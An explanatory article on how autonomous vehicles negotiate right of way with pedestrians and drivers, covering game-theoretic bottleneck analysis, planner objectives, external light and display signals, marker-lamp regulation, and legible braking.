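# Autonomous vehicles and human road users: misaligned objectives and failures of communication

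## How road users coordinate and what a driverless car changes

An autonomous vehicle (AV) drives itself with no human driver, at least within a defined area and set of conditions. It shares the road with pedestrians, cyclists, drivers, police officers and ambulance crews. These road users constantly settle among themselves who moves first, usually so smoothly that they hardly notice. An AV has to take part in this coordination, and it can fail because it pursues a different objective from the people around it, misreads them, or moves in ways they cannot interpret.

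Two cars meeting where a road narrows illustrate most of the coordination problem. Suppose the pavement juts out on both sides, leaving room for one car at a time, and a northbound and a southbound car arrive at about the same moment. Both drivers want to go straight through, but one has to wait. London has many streets like this. According to The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026), Alphabet's Waymo, the British company Wayve and China's Baidu are testing there, though analysts think wider deployment may not come until 2027 or 2028.

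### Who goes first

The law settles some of these meetings by giving one side right of way, or legal priority. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should give way to oncoming vehicles before pulling out around a parked car (*Using the road*). On a single-track road, they should give way to anyone coming uphill whenever they can, reversing to a passing place if they must (*General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*). But the Code's rules only set out when to give way and never entitle anyone to go. They also give neither driver priority where the road narrows equally on both sides and there is no sign.

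People bend priority rules even where the law is clear. *Cooperative Automated Driving for Bottleneck Scenarios in Mixed Traffic* (2024) deals with a two-way street where an obstruction blocks one lane. Drivers in the free lane have priority but can give it up, and the paper's ideal for dense traffic is that both sides flow at the same rate. Strict priority would not produce that, since a steady stream in the free lane could hold up the other side indefinitely. People expect one another to let a few cars through, although no law requires it. Germany's rule of priority to the right has developed similar informal exceptions. In a study described in Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, drivers and cyclists were more likely to give up their priority when they were turning right, had arrived later, or faced someone already near the centre of the road.

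For *Communication Between Drivers in a Road Bottleneck Scenario*, Schuler, Quante and colleagues (2022) filmed a street in Braunschweig, Germany, where wider pavements take almost two metres off the roadway and neither direction has priority. They coded 100 meetings between two cars. In 60 of these, the driver who arrived second went through first. A side road just north of the gap may have made drivers from that direction slow down, so this figure may not hold elsewhere. The order of passing was related to how people drove. Of those who went first, 42% held their speed and line, and another 21% slowed and then sped up again. Those who went second mostly slowed and pulled towards the side of the road, and some of them then stopped. In 77% of the meetings, the driver who ended up waiting was the first to change behaviour.

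Schuler and colleagues counted 838 signals, nearly all of which were movements of the car. The rest were hand gestures. The published test statistic implies that there were five of these, and three were thanks after the event. Nobody flashed their headlights or used an indicator.

Movement that also shows intent, such as early braking or edging forward, is implicit communication. A signal whose only purpose is to inform, such as a wave, a horn, a light or a text display, is explicit communication. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two by whether the behaviour changes the road user's own movement or perception. Braking to let someone through changes the driver's movement, so it is implicit, while a wave changes neither movement nor perception, so it is explicit. Drivers also combine movements into something close to a conversation. In *Driverless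 cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction, describes drivers making and accepting offers, requesting things and showing urgency.

### The narrow road as a game of chicken

The figures below show the seconds each car loses in each outcome. They are invented, but their ranking is realistic. If both cars go, they collide or jam nose to nose, and each loses 100 seconds. If only one goes, it loses nothing and the waiting car loses 3. If both wait, each loses 2 before either tries again.

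| | Southbound goes | Southbound waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Northbound goes** | Each loses 100 | Northbound loses 0, southbound loses 3 |
| **Northbound waits** | Northbound loses 3, southbound loses 0 | Each loses 2 |

Two road users who meet where only one can pass are in a game of chicken, in which each wants the other to yield and both lose heavily if neither does. In *A Real Bottleneck Scenario with a Wizard of Oz Automated Vehicle* (Şahin Ippoliti, Daudrich and colleagues, 2023), 24 people drove their own cars towards a narrowing on a real road and met a car that only appeared to drive itself. Cues that this car was speeding up or slowing down changed the drivers' choices.

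A party's best response is the action that serves it best, given what the other party does. If the southbound car goes, the northbound driver loses 100 by going and 3 by waiting, so she should wait. If the southbound car waits, she loses nothing by going and 2 by waiting, so she should go. The same reasoning applies to the southbound driver. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which the northbound car goes and the southbound car waits, and one in which the southbound car goes and the northbound car waits. They are stable because neither driver would gain by changing only their own action. The losses in the table give no reason to expect one outcome rather than the other.

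There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both drivers choose at random. Let *p* be the probability that the other car goes. Going then costs 100*p* on average, and waiting costs 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which comes to 2 + *p*. A driver will leave the choice to chance only if the two costs are equal:

100*p* = 2 + *p*, so *p* = 2/99, or about 2%.

Two drivers who behave like this both wait in about 96% of meetings and both go in roughly one in 2,450. Each loses 2.02 seconds on average, more than the 1.5 seconds they would lose by taking turns.

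By the same calculation, going is a driver's best response only if the chance of the other car going is below 2/99, so she needs to be about 98% confident that it will wait. Strangers rarely start out that confident. Real drivers become that confident because, unlike the players in the table, they can watch each other for several seconds before committing. A car that brakes early and pulls towards the kerb removes most of the doubt.

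If a car is known always to wait, a driver who meets it loses no time by going and 2 seconds by waiting, so going is always the best response. An AV with that reputation would give up the gap to every driver who recognised it, at least if drivers care only about their own time.

### What disappears with the driver

Without a driver in the southbound car, some of the communication is lost. Nobody can wave the northbound driver through, raise a hand in thanks or meet her eye. Under Markkula and colleagues' definition, eye contact is mostly implicit communication, because looking at someone changes what the looker perceives and also shows the other person that they are being looked at. A driver who pointedly does not look at a waiting pedestrian may also be making it clear that he will not stop. An AV's sensors do not usually turn towards what they detect, so, as Markkula and colleagues point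 out, they do not show people what the car has detected. People have to infer this from how the car moves.

Finally, a driver stuck at the gap can wind down the window and ask the other driver to back up, but if the other car is empty, there may be no one to ask.

It is unclear how much this matters on a narrow road. The drivers in Schuler and colleagues' study barely gestured, but the coders did not record where anyone looked, so eye contact may have played a part that the study missed. *Investigating driver responses to automated vehicles in a bottleneck scenario* (Yang, Lee and Madigan, 2025) tested 40 drivers in a simulator. Before each trial, the researchers told them whether the oncoming car was automated or driven by a person, although the same program drove both. The drivers responded to the two alike, and relied most on whether the car moved sideways as it approached. They may be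 warier on a real street, where a collision could hurt someone. Still, both studies suggest that an AV whose movements are easy to read could manage such a meeting without a visible driver.

### How an AV drives

To move, an AV has to perceive, predict and plan, and it repeats this cycle many times a second. Some developers train a single neural network to do most of this at once, but the tasks are the same.

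Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and laser scanners into a picture of the scene, including other road users, lanes, drivable space and the car's own position. At the narrowing, it must also locate the gap and estimate its length. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning then selects a path and a speed. *Scene Modeling of Autonomous Vehicles Avoiding Stationary and Moving Vehicles* (2024) shows that much of this is geometry. The method compares, at each point along the road, the space the AV needs with the space the oncoming vehicle needs. The cars can pass only where the two spaces do not overlap, which is called a "meeting gap". If advancing and stopping are not enough, the AV can create further gaps by moving towards the edge of the road or reversing.

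Geometry determines where the cars could pass, but who should wait depends on the objective, which enters at the planning stage. A typical planner scores every candidate path by adding up collision risk, delay, harsh braking and broken rules, each with a weight that engineers have set or the system has learned, and picks the path with the lowest score. In the AIhub essay *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), Astrid Rakow and colleagues note that developers typically optimise for safety and efficiency, and not necessarily for social acceptance.

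If the engineers weight a collision at 10,000 seconds instead of 100, the threshold for going drops from 2/99 to 2/9,999, so the planner sends the car forward only if the predicted chance of the other car going is below 0.02%. The higher weight is defensible because a hundred seconds is far too low for a crash, and most human drivers would presumably agree. They still get through because they can read the oncoming driver well enough to be nearly certain the other car won't go. An AV that gives collisions the same weight but predicts people less well will wait.

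### Three causes of failure

When road users fail to coordinate at a gap, they may want different things, misread each other, or follow incompatible conventions. The distinction matters because a remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination from conflict. The paper is about groups of AI agents, but the distinction also applies to a person meeting a machine. Miscoordination is a failure between parties who want the same outcome but choose incompatible actions. Conflict is a failure between parties whose objectives differ, and the paper counts any result as conflict if another result would have left one party better off and neither worse off. Two cars that both go into the gap clearly meet this definition. The case where both wait is less straightforward. Sending one car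 through would delay the other by 3 seconds instead of 2, leaving it worse off. But if they tossed a coin for who goes first, each would wait 1.5 seconds on average, so both would be better off.

Strictly, miscoordination requires identical preferences, which two drivers who each want to go first do not have. But Hammond and colleagues treat the preferences of two AVs on the same road as close enough to identical, because a collision would harm both far more than getting ahead would benefit either. The same is true on the narrow road, where the drivers disagree over 3 seconds but both want to avoid a loss of 100.

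Even an AV that serves its passenger perfectly is in a game of chicken with other drivers, because each does better if the other yields, but both do badly if neither yields. Faulty engineering can make this worse by giving the AV a misaligned objective, one that ranks outcomes differently from how the people affected would rank them or how the designers intended. For example, a planner with no penalty for delay would rate a standoff as equal to a clean pass, while the passenger and the drivers queued behind would rate the standoff much worse.

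Road users can fail to coordinate even when their aims don't conflict, because one misreads the other. A driver who slows because she is about to park doesn't need the gap, but an AV that predicts she is coming through will wait for her. Rakow and colleagues call this a believed conflict, as opposed to an actual one. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf warn that the expectations designers build into an AV may not match how people behave, and that people's expectations of an AV may not match how it behaves.

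Brown has filmed self-driving cars at American four-way stops, where drivers are supposed to leave in the order they arrived. He says in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that a self-driving car waits a very long time and sometimes sets off at the same moment as another car, then stops again. The people around it cannot tell whether it is going. His colleague Hannah Pelikan, who filmed automated shuttle buses, adds that human interaction has no "time-out mode", so others must interpret a machine's halt even when it stops because it is uncertain. An earlier study by Brown and two colleagues drew on 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, according to the University of Copenhagen (2023). Because people tend to upload unusual moments, such footage is good evidence of how these encounters break down but not of how often they do.

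Road users can also fail to coordinate because they follow different conventions. A convention is one of several workable rules that helps only if everyone follows the same one, such as driving on the right. Hammond and colleagues produced such a clash in an experiment with AI models trained on US and Indian driving rules. Flashing headlights can cause one in everyday driving. Under The Highway Code a flash means only "I am here", and drivers should never assume that it invites them to proceed. In the research that Markkula and colleagues reviewed, drivers flashed both to let someone else go first and to announce that they were going first themselves. Suppose the northbound driver flashes to offer the gap, and the southbound AV follows the Code and stays put. Neither moves, even though the AV going first would suit the driver and satisfy the AV's objective. Changing that objective would not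 help, and neither would better cameras if the AV had already detected the flash.

To someone on the pavement, the AV in that last example looks the same as one whose planner gives too much weight to avoiding collisions, or one that has mistaken a parking driver for an oncoming one. Researchers therefore disagree about the remedy. Some would add signals to the outside of the car, and others would have it communicate through movement alone. A third approach is to plan around how people will react to the car's own actions. A fourth is to give weight to other people's interests, and engineers can express that weight as an angle called social value orientation. A fifth relies on fixed rules and cautious stopping, so that the AV obeys the law and, when it cannot safely continue, enters a stable state called the minimal risk condition, usually a standstill. A sixth is to have the AV learn to drive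 among people from recorded traffic and simulation. Supporters of these approaches disagree about whether pedestrians need more than the car's movement, whether people take advantage of a car that always yields, why driverless cars have failed around police, firefighters and school buses, and whether driving more like a person makes the roads safer.

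## The case for signals on the outside of the car

A pedestrian waiting at a kerb sees a robotaxi slow down. It may be stopping for her, or it may be pulling in to collect a passenger and could then move off just as she steps out. There is no driver to nod or wave her across, and she cannot tell from the car's movement alone which it is doing. External human-machine interfaces (eHMIs) are lights, displays, sounds or projections that an AV uses to signal to people outside it. Their supporters want AVs to resolve cases like this one with an explicit signal.

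*From Passersby to Placemaking* (2026) describes eHMIs as effectively replacing a driver's eye contact and gestures. *Designing Interactions With Shared AVs in Complex Urban Mobility Scenarios* (2024) notes that researchers see the greatest need for them in dense urban areas, where vehicles and pedestrians share space and must negotiate right of way.

Supporters also argue that an AV could signal more than a human driver can. A driver can look at only one person at a time, whereas an AV watches in every direction at once and could respond to people in all of them. It could warn a cyclist that a door is about to open, or announce a stop before the car visibly slows. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reports that some supporters hope for "superhuman performance" from signals that complement the car's movement.

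### From one patent to seventy concepts

The first known patent on the idea came from Google. In *Pedestrian notifications*, Urmson, Mahon and colleagues (2015) reasoned that a pedestrian may not feel reassured enough to cross when a car stops but no driver signals to her. Google filed for the patent in December 2013, as a continuation of a September 2012 application, and the US patent office granted it in February 2015.

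In the patent's method, the car's computer estimates whether a person is likely to cross, using her speed, heading and distance from the road or a crosswalk. It then projects her path and checks whether it meets the car's. If the paths meet, the computer works out whether the car can stop in time within its braking limits, and whether slowing down would let her cross with a set distance to spare. It then chooses to stop, slow down or carry on, and notifies her of the choice.

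The signal therefore reports a decision that the planner has already made. It can help a pedestrian who would otherwise misread the car, but it doesn't correct the car's mistakes about the pedestrian. If the software wrongly predicts that she will stay on the pavement, she gets no signal.

Urmson and colleagues listed illuminated walk and don't-walk signs, text, chimes, a speaker announcing "safe to cross" or "coming through", a robotic hand, and robotic eyes to show the pedestrian that the car has detected her. One drawing has a stop sign on the side of the car. The sign is supposed to mean that the pedestrian should stop because the car won't, but she could easily take it to mean that the car is about to stop.

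Carmakers and their suppliers followed with their own concepts. Mercedes-Benz's F 015 projected a crosswalk onto the road, Audi proposed headlight lasers that spelled out "Stop!", Jaguar Land Rover tried virtual eyes, and the engineering firm Semcon designed a car that smiled. Tran and colleagues recount that by 2020, Dey and others had collected 70 concepts from companies and universities and sorted them with an 18-item taxonomy. Of these concepts, 64% could have been built with widely available technology, such as light strips.

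### Light, text, projection, eyes and sound

Light is the most studied medium, with 163 publications in Tran and colleagues' count. A strip of LEDs is simple to fit and can be visible from all sides, but a pulsing or sweeping light has no obvious meaning. People have to learn what each pattern means, which they can do only if manufacturers use the same ones.

Screens come next, with 153 publications. Text and symbols need less learning than abstract light signals, but text works only for people who know the language and can read it from where they are standing, and a symbol that is obvious in one country may confuse people in another. Projection (37 publications) puts the message on the road, often as a zebra crossing or as the car's intended path. Like other visual signals, it works less well in bad weather and poor light.

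Eyes and faces (47 publications) use a cue that people already understand. An animated pair of eyes can turn towards a pedestrian, much as a driver's would, even though the car's cameras are somewhere else. Sound (44 publications) can reach people who cannot see the car or are not looking at it, but it is hard to hear on a noisy street, and several cars making announcements at once could confuse people. Some researchers have tried vibrating phones and watches, which help only people who carry the right device. Few studies compare one medium with another, and those that do have small samples, so there is little basis for calling any one the best.

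### Statements and instructions

Designers must decide what the signal should mean as well as which medium to use. An AV that is stopping for the pedestrian at the kerb could show her any of the following.

| Message | Example | What she still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A lamp that means software is driving | Whether the car has detected her and whether it will stop |
| Detection | Eyes that turn towards her | Whether the car will stop |
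| Intent | A sign reading "Stopping" | Whether the rest of the road is clear |
| Instruction | A sign reading "Safe to cross" | Whether the sign is meant for her, and whether to trust it |

A signal that the car has detected a pedestrian comes closest to what eye contact used to provide. It reassures her, and its absence could be a useful warning. But a car can detect someone and still have good reason to keep going, just as a driver can look straight at a pedestrian and drive on. She more urgently needs to know what the car intends to do. According to Tran and colleagues, studies often rank signals of intent above signals of detection, though not always, and some designs combine the two.

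Researchers call a message allocentric if it describes the car's state or intent, and egocentric if it addresses the pedestrian directly and says what to do. The reviews that Tran and colleagues compared generally favour allocentric messages, because people are less likely to misunderstand them and because an instruction may not suit several pedestrians at once. "Stopping" is true for everyone who can see the sign, but "Safe to cross" may be true for a woman at the kerb and false for a child further along, who would step out in front of a van in the next lane. To give that instruction responsibly, the AV would have to account for every other vehicle on the road, whereas it can announce that it is stopping based on its own plan alone.

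Pedestrians do not always agree with the reviews. Some studies found that they preferred advice to information about the vehicle, while others found no effect. An instruction saves the pedestrian a step of reasoning, which could matter to a child or someone in a hurry. But the preference may partly reflect how researchers test these designs. Tran and colleagues find the field saturated with small virtual-reality studies of pedestrians crossing in front of passenger cars. An instruction has almost no chance of misleading a participant who faces a single car on an otherwise empty road.

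### Timing, colour and the wrong recipient

*External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) reviews research finding that some pedestrians start looking at the windscreen when a car is about 25 metres away, while others want information sooner. At 30 km/h, a car covers 25 metres in 3 seconds. If it brakes at a moderate 3 metres per second squared and stops 3 metres short of the pedestrian, it does not need to start braking until it is about 15 metres away. For a little over a second, she is watching a car that may already be planning to stop but is not yet slowing, and a light could signal that plan. At 50 km/h, the same car would have to brake from about 35 metres, so she would already see it slowing when she looked.

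An early signal also commits the car sooner. If the AV signals at 25 metres that it will stop and then reclassifies the pedestrian as someone waiting for a bus, it has to either stop unnecessarily or withdraw a signal that she may have started to act on.

Colour can be ambiguous in the same way as the stop sign in Google's patent. A green light on the front of a car could mean that the pedestrian may go or that the car is going. Red, amber and white lights already have other uses on vehicles. Reviews have therefore recommended colours with no established meaning in traffic, such as cyan, a blue-green that manufacturers and regulators also call turquoise.

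It is harder for a signal to reach one person among many. Tran and colleagues found 43 publications on encounters with several pedestrians or vehicles, but only 13 on whether a signal can single out a particular road user. Designers have proposed directional sound, messages to people's phones, and displays that face only one side of the car. Uber and Lyft patented systems that adapt the display to the recipient's location. All of these depend on the AV identifying who needs the message. A bystander may still see or hear it, though this does less harm if the message is allocentric.

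### What 620 publications add up to

Tran and colleagues investigated whether this research was converging, diverging or stalling. On 9 July 2025 they searched four databases and found 2,400 records, or 1,961 after removing duplicates. Screening left 512, and they added 108 from the reference lists of earlier reviews. Of the resulting 620 publications, dated 2014 to 2025, 563 were mainly about eHMIs. The first author coded them all by hand. The team also compared the findings of 55 reviews and taxonomies, searched for the patents, concepts and deployed designs of 47 companies, and collected the regulations and standards mentioned in the literature.

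The field grew quickly from 2018 and has since produced around 90 to 100 publications in most years. Pedestrians appear in 424 of them, drivers in 73 and cyclists in 51. Only three deal with first responders or construction workers, and only ten with places where AVs already operate. Because Tran and colleagues identified road users and vehicle types from titles and abstracts alone, these figures may miss some work. The counts measure researchers' attention, not whether a design succeeds. The team considered pooling the results statistically but did not, because studies used the same label for different measurements and often omitted effect sizes.

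Researchers agree that AVs need to communicate with pedestrians, and that messages describing the car work better than messages telling pedestrians what to do. They still disagree about whether this requires an external human-machine interface (eHMI), and many keep testing small variations on familiar designs.

Tran and colleagues also describe how the range of signals narrows between research and the road. Research and concept cars explore a very wide range of designs, from smiling grilles to projected crosswalks. Companies then deploy a few robust lights and sounds, and regulators permit fewer still, mostly by restricting colour, brightness and position. Tran and colleagues see this narrowing as convergence rather than loss, and compare it to the history of indicators and brake lights, which began as optional additions to hand signals and became standard. They would like regulators to set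 a minimal common signal and let manufacturers add to it where a particular street or group of people needs more.

The comparison with indicators is too favourable to the AV signals that have made it through so far. An indicator shows what a car is about to do, but the signal that regulators are closest to standardising for AVs is a lamp showing that the car is driving itself (the first row of the table above). A pedestrian at the kerb can't tell from this lamp whether the robotaxi is stopping for her.

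### What AVs on the road display

Waymo has added signals in stages. In 2020 it introduced a dome of LEDs on the roof, at first to help riders find their car. By 2023, according to Tran and colleagues, the dome also displayed yellow and green icons to warn of people crossing or of passengers getting in and out. It could alert cyclists that a door was about to open, and the car could communicate with emergency crews by sound. In 2025 Waymo added the reversing beeps that the law required. These signals mostly describe what is happening around the car, as the reviews advise.

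Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, relies on coloured lights and ordinary indicators. Two earlier companies, Navya and Drive.ai, went further and tried text, symbols and emoji.

Tran and colleagues found no publicly documented, widely deployed eHMI on Baidu's and Pony.ai's Chinese robotaxis, which communicate mainly through their movement. They caution that they used only English-language sources and that Chinese practice is poorly documented. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, includes a photograph of a Chinese robotaxi with blue-green lamps at the rear. Its author did not know whether the lamps stayed on when a person was driving. If they did, they would only identify the type of vehicle.

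Mercedes-Benz uses turquoise lamps for Drive Pilot, a system that drives the car in limited conditions while the person at the wheel stays ready to take over. Potter reports in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that the company tested the lamps in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025.

### What lighting rules allow

Existing rules block many eHMIs without mentioning them. The American lighting standard, FMVSS 108, restricts the colours, positions, brightness and flashing of exterior lamps. A UN regulation allows headlamps to project only white symbols onto the road. Tran and colleagues report that Singapore, by contrast, requires AVs being trialled to show distinctive lighting in automated mode.

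The main exception under discussion elsewhere is the automated-driving marker lamp, which shows only that the car is driving itself. The engineering body SAE International first published guidelines for it in 2019 and revised them in *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), a recommended practice with no legal force.

The German motoring club ADAC wants such lamps so that human drivers will not expect an answer to their gestures. This modest goal would spare the northbound driver on the narrow road from waving at an empty car. UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a proposal to the UN, gives reasons that have more to do with public administration: social acceptance, traffic enforcement and a clear path for emergency vehicles.

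The UN still has no separate regulation for the lamps, though the lighting working party of its Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which drafts vehicle rules for Europe, Japan and many other countries, has been discussing them for several years. In October 2025, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp* (2025), the working party's chair and several experts supported lamps that all road users, including pedestrians, could see from any direction. The June 2026 draft, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, would have required front and rear lamps that came on automatically, with no manual switch. By September the draft was less strict. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), from an international group of lighting experts, covers lamps only "if fitted" and tentatively leaves room for prohibiting their use. The experts had not yet decided which vehicles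 the rules should cover, whether a lamp could share its housing with an indicator, or whether it could go on the roof.

Potter reports that in October 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also proposed a rule, which would let manufacturers fit four to eight cyan lamps, one or two each on the front, rear, left and right of the car. The lamps would come on only when nobody was expected to watch the road, and they would all switch on and off together. The public would have 30 days to comment after the notice appeared in the Federal Register.

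Both the American draft and the September proposal to the UN require a steady light, which is hard to mistake for an indicator or an emergency vehicle's light. But this requirement prevents designers from using a pulse or a sweep to show that the car is giving way, which was the purpose of many of the light strips in the research. The American draft would also forbid extra cyan lights along the body.

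China, by contrast, has barred blue-green lamps from new vehicles from 27 July 2026, according to Sixth Tone's *Out of the Blue* (2026). The carmaker Li Auto introduced the lamps there in 2022, and most Chinese brands copied them. The current standard permits only white, red, yellow and amber. A state-affiliated standards institute said that the lamps caused glare at night, and that other drivers were more likely to cut in front of cars displaying them or to follow too closely. Some manufacturers had built the lamps into the indicators, so turn signals could glow blue. Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026) reports that regulators have not decided what to do about the hundreds of thousands of cars that already have the lamps.

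Most of those cars were not AVs. Their lamps showed that a driver-assistance system was on and that a person was still responsible for watching the road. Under the American draft, the same colour would mean that nobody had to watch the road, and a convention cannot work if one colour has both meanings. According to the trade publication Driving Vision News, the final text of China's revised lamp standard left out the turquoise lamp while regulators seek consensus, but it allows vehicles to project signals onto the road and does not limit them to a set list of symbols, as UN rules do.

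## The case for communicating through movement

Pedestrians may be able to tell more from an AV's movement than supporters of added signals assume. In *Hello, is it me you're stopping for?* (Lee, 2024), 30 people wearing virtual-reality headsets decided whether to cross in front of a car that was slowing down, sometimes to let them cross and sometimes not. They crossed more often when the car was yielding, which they could judge from its movement alone. Supporters of communicating through movement hold that road users already communicate mostly through speed, position and timing. They want engineers to make an AV's movements easy to understand before adding anything to its bodywork.

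Drivers' own accounts support communicating through movement. In a study of German motorways that Lee and Domeyer summarise, drivers kept spoken diaries of lane changes. Movements made up 42% of the cues, features of the situation, such as the space between vehicles, 45%, and explicit signals, such as indicators, only 13%.

An AV also cannot avoid communicating through its movement. Amann, Probst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* that a vehicle's behaviour reveals something about its intention even if nobody meant it to. People will draw conclusions from a vehicle's braking even if engineers ignore what it looks like from the pavement.

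### What movements offer and request

Brown and his colleagues identify five elements of communication between drivers: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Indicating is an explicit signal, and the other four are movement. The table lists some common movements, what each usually means, and an innocent reason for making it that could mislead an observer.

| Movement | Usual meaning | Another possible reason |
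|---|---|---|
| Braking early and lightly | An offer to let someone go first | A speed bump or junction ahead |
| Braking late and hard | A warning to stay back | The software detected the person late |
| Stopping well short | An offer to cross | Waiting for a passenger |
| Edging forward | A request to go next | Getting a view past a parked van |
| Moving towards the kerb | An offer to let someone through | Pulling in to park |
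| Leaving a gap ahead | An offer to let someone merge | A cautious following distance |

Researchers have studied braking most closely. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) found seven studies that varied how the AV drove. When the car slowed early, people could tell it was giving way, started crossing sooner and felt comfortable doing so. Harsh braking makes pedestrians keep away, according to *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024). Software that optimises for time can easily brake too late or too harshly. The AV company Motional notes that a driverless car may brake over a shorter distance than a human driver would, which can confuse people watching.

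Where the car stops matters too. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cites evidence that pedestrians rely more on a car's distance than on how soon it would reach them. If so, a car that creeps up to the crossing point may deter pedestrians who have plenty of time to cross, while one that stops well back leaves them less doubt that they can go.

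A driver's sideways movement can show whether they are yielding. In *Using distributed simulations to investigate driver-pedestrian interactions and kinematic cues*, Yang, Lee and colleagues had drivers and pedestrians meet in linked simulators. Lee and Domeyer report that the drivers moved towards pedestrians when yielding and away from them when not. For a pedestrian waiting at the near kerb, this matches the behaviour on the narrow road, where drivers who gave way also pulled towards the side. Drivers who mean to carry on presumably move out to leave more room.

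### Legible motion

Roboticists have defined readable movement mathematically. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that legibility and predictability can conflict. Motion is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the goal from the path so far, and predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect.

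When a robot reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together, a straight reach is efficient and is what anyone who knows the target would expect. But for most of the way, the hand could be heading for either bottle. If the hand first swings out to the right, the path is longer and a little odd, but an observer can soon tell that the robot is reaching for the right-hand bottle. Similarly, a car's passenger may know that the car is about to stop, so smooth, efficient braking suits her. A pedestrian who doesn't know this needs legible braking, which makes it clear early on that the car is stopping.

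Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that the observer expects efficient movement. Let *C* be the cost of the path so far, in whatever terms the observer thinks matter, such as distance or effort. Let *V*(*x* → *G*) be the cost of the cheapest path from a point *x* to a goal *G*, and let *P*(*G*) be how likely the observer thought that goal was at the outset. Then

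*P*(*G* | path so far) ∝ *P*(*G*) × exp(−[*C* + *V*(now → *G*) − *V*(start → *G*)]).

The square brackets contain the extra cost of reaching *G* by this path instead of by the lowest-cost path. A goal becomes less likely as this extra cost rises. The observer calculates this likelihood for every possible goal and scales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the pedestrian initially thinks the car is equally likely to stop or drive past. In invented units, light braking wastes nothing if the car means to stop and 0.5 if it means to drive past, since it would have to speed up again. The formula then gives a 62% chance that the car is stopping. Firmer braking wastes 0.5 if the car means to stop and 3 if it means to drive past. The difference is now 2.5 instead of 0.5, so the chance rises to 92%. Exaggerated braking helps because it would make even less sense if the car meant to drive past.

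To plan legible motion, the robot scores each possible path by the probability that an observer would give to the true goal, averaged over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ *P*(true goal | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The weight *f*(*t*) is larger near the start of the movement, so an early correct inference counts for more than a late one. One choice is *T* − *t*, where *T* is the movement's duration. The planner begins with the efficient path and adjusts it step by step to raise the score.

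If unconstrained, the planner can exaggerate without limit, because under its formula a stranger path can always be stronger evidence of the robot's goal. But people who see a very strange path start to think the robot is broken or doing something else. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how inefficient the path can be. In its user studies, exaggeration within that limit made the goal easier to read, while exaggeration beyond it left people confused and less confident.

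In comparisons of single movements, legible movements had a real but modest advantage over predictable ones. Some of the 432 people recruited online watched a dot, a robot or a person reach for one of two objects and stopped the video once they knew which. On a score that rewarded quick, correct answers, legible movements averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The type of movement explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

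A side result matters more for cars. Other participants rated how well each movement matched what they had expected, and the straight reach scored better for the dot and the person but not for the robot. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected the robot to move, all five gave different reasons for different paths. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. The formula works only if the planner has an accurate model of what the observer considers efficient, and pedestrians may have equally varied ideas about how a driverless car should brake.

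### Two ways of braking for a pedestrian

Amann and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a car that wants a pedestrian to cross. Far from the car, they write, pedestrians decide mainly by the time gap, which is the car's distance divided by its speed. Those who find the gap too short then wait for clear signs of yielding. Their model combines two estimates of the chance that she will cross, where *τ* is the time gap in seconds and *r* is the rate at which it is changing:

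- from the gap: 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1.2(*τ* − 5)))
- from the car's behaviour: 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1.7(*r* − 0.5)))

At constant speed, the gap shrinks by one second every second, so *r* is −1. Braking raises *r*, and firm enough braking makes the gap start to grow.

Suppose a car is 40 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, which gives her a gap of 4 seconds. It could brake at 1.25 metres per second squared and stop exactly at her crossing point after 8 seconds. Or it could brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, which would stop it 20 metres short after 4 seconds if it kept braking that hard. The table assumes that she looks once a second and gives the two estimates equal weight.

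| Time since braking began | Light braking: time gap | Light braking: chance she has set off | Firmer braking: time gap | Firmer braking: chance she has set off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3.5 s | 15% | 4.2 s | 36% |
| 2 seconds | 3.0 s | 25% | 5.0 s | 79% |
| 3 seconds | 2.5 s | 33% | 8.5 s | over 99% |

Both cars are yielding and would stop in time. But under light braking the time gap keeps shrinking until the car stops, so for several seconds it looks much like a car that is going to drive past. When the car brakes matters as much as how hard it brakes. If it held its speed for two seconds and then braked at 2.5, it would stop exactly at the crossing point, but there would be only a 12% chance that she had set off by the time it began to brake.

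Firmer braking need not delay the passenger. After two seconds the car is 25 metres away and doing 18 km/h. If the pedestrian sets off then, she can cross a 3.5-metre lane in about two and a half seconds at a normal walking pace. The car could release its brakes and roll on at 18 km/h, reaching the crossing point after she has left the lane. The lightly braking car would come to a stop.

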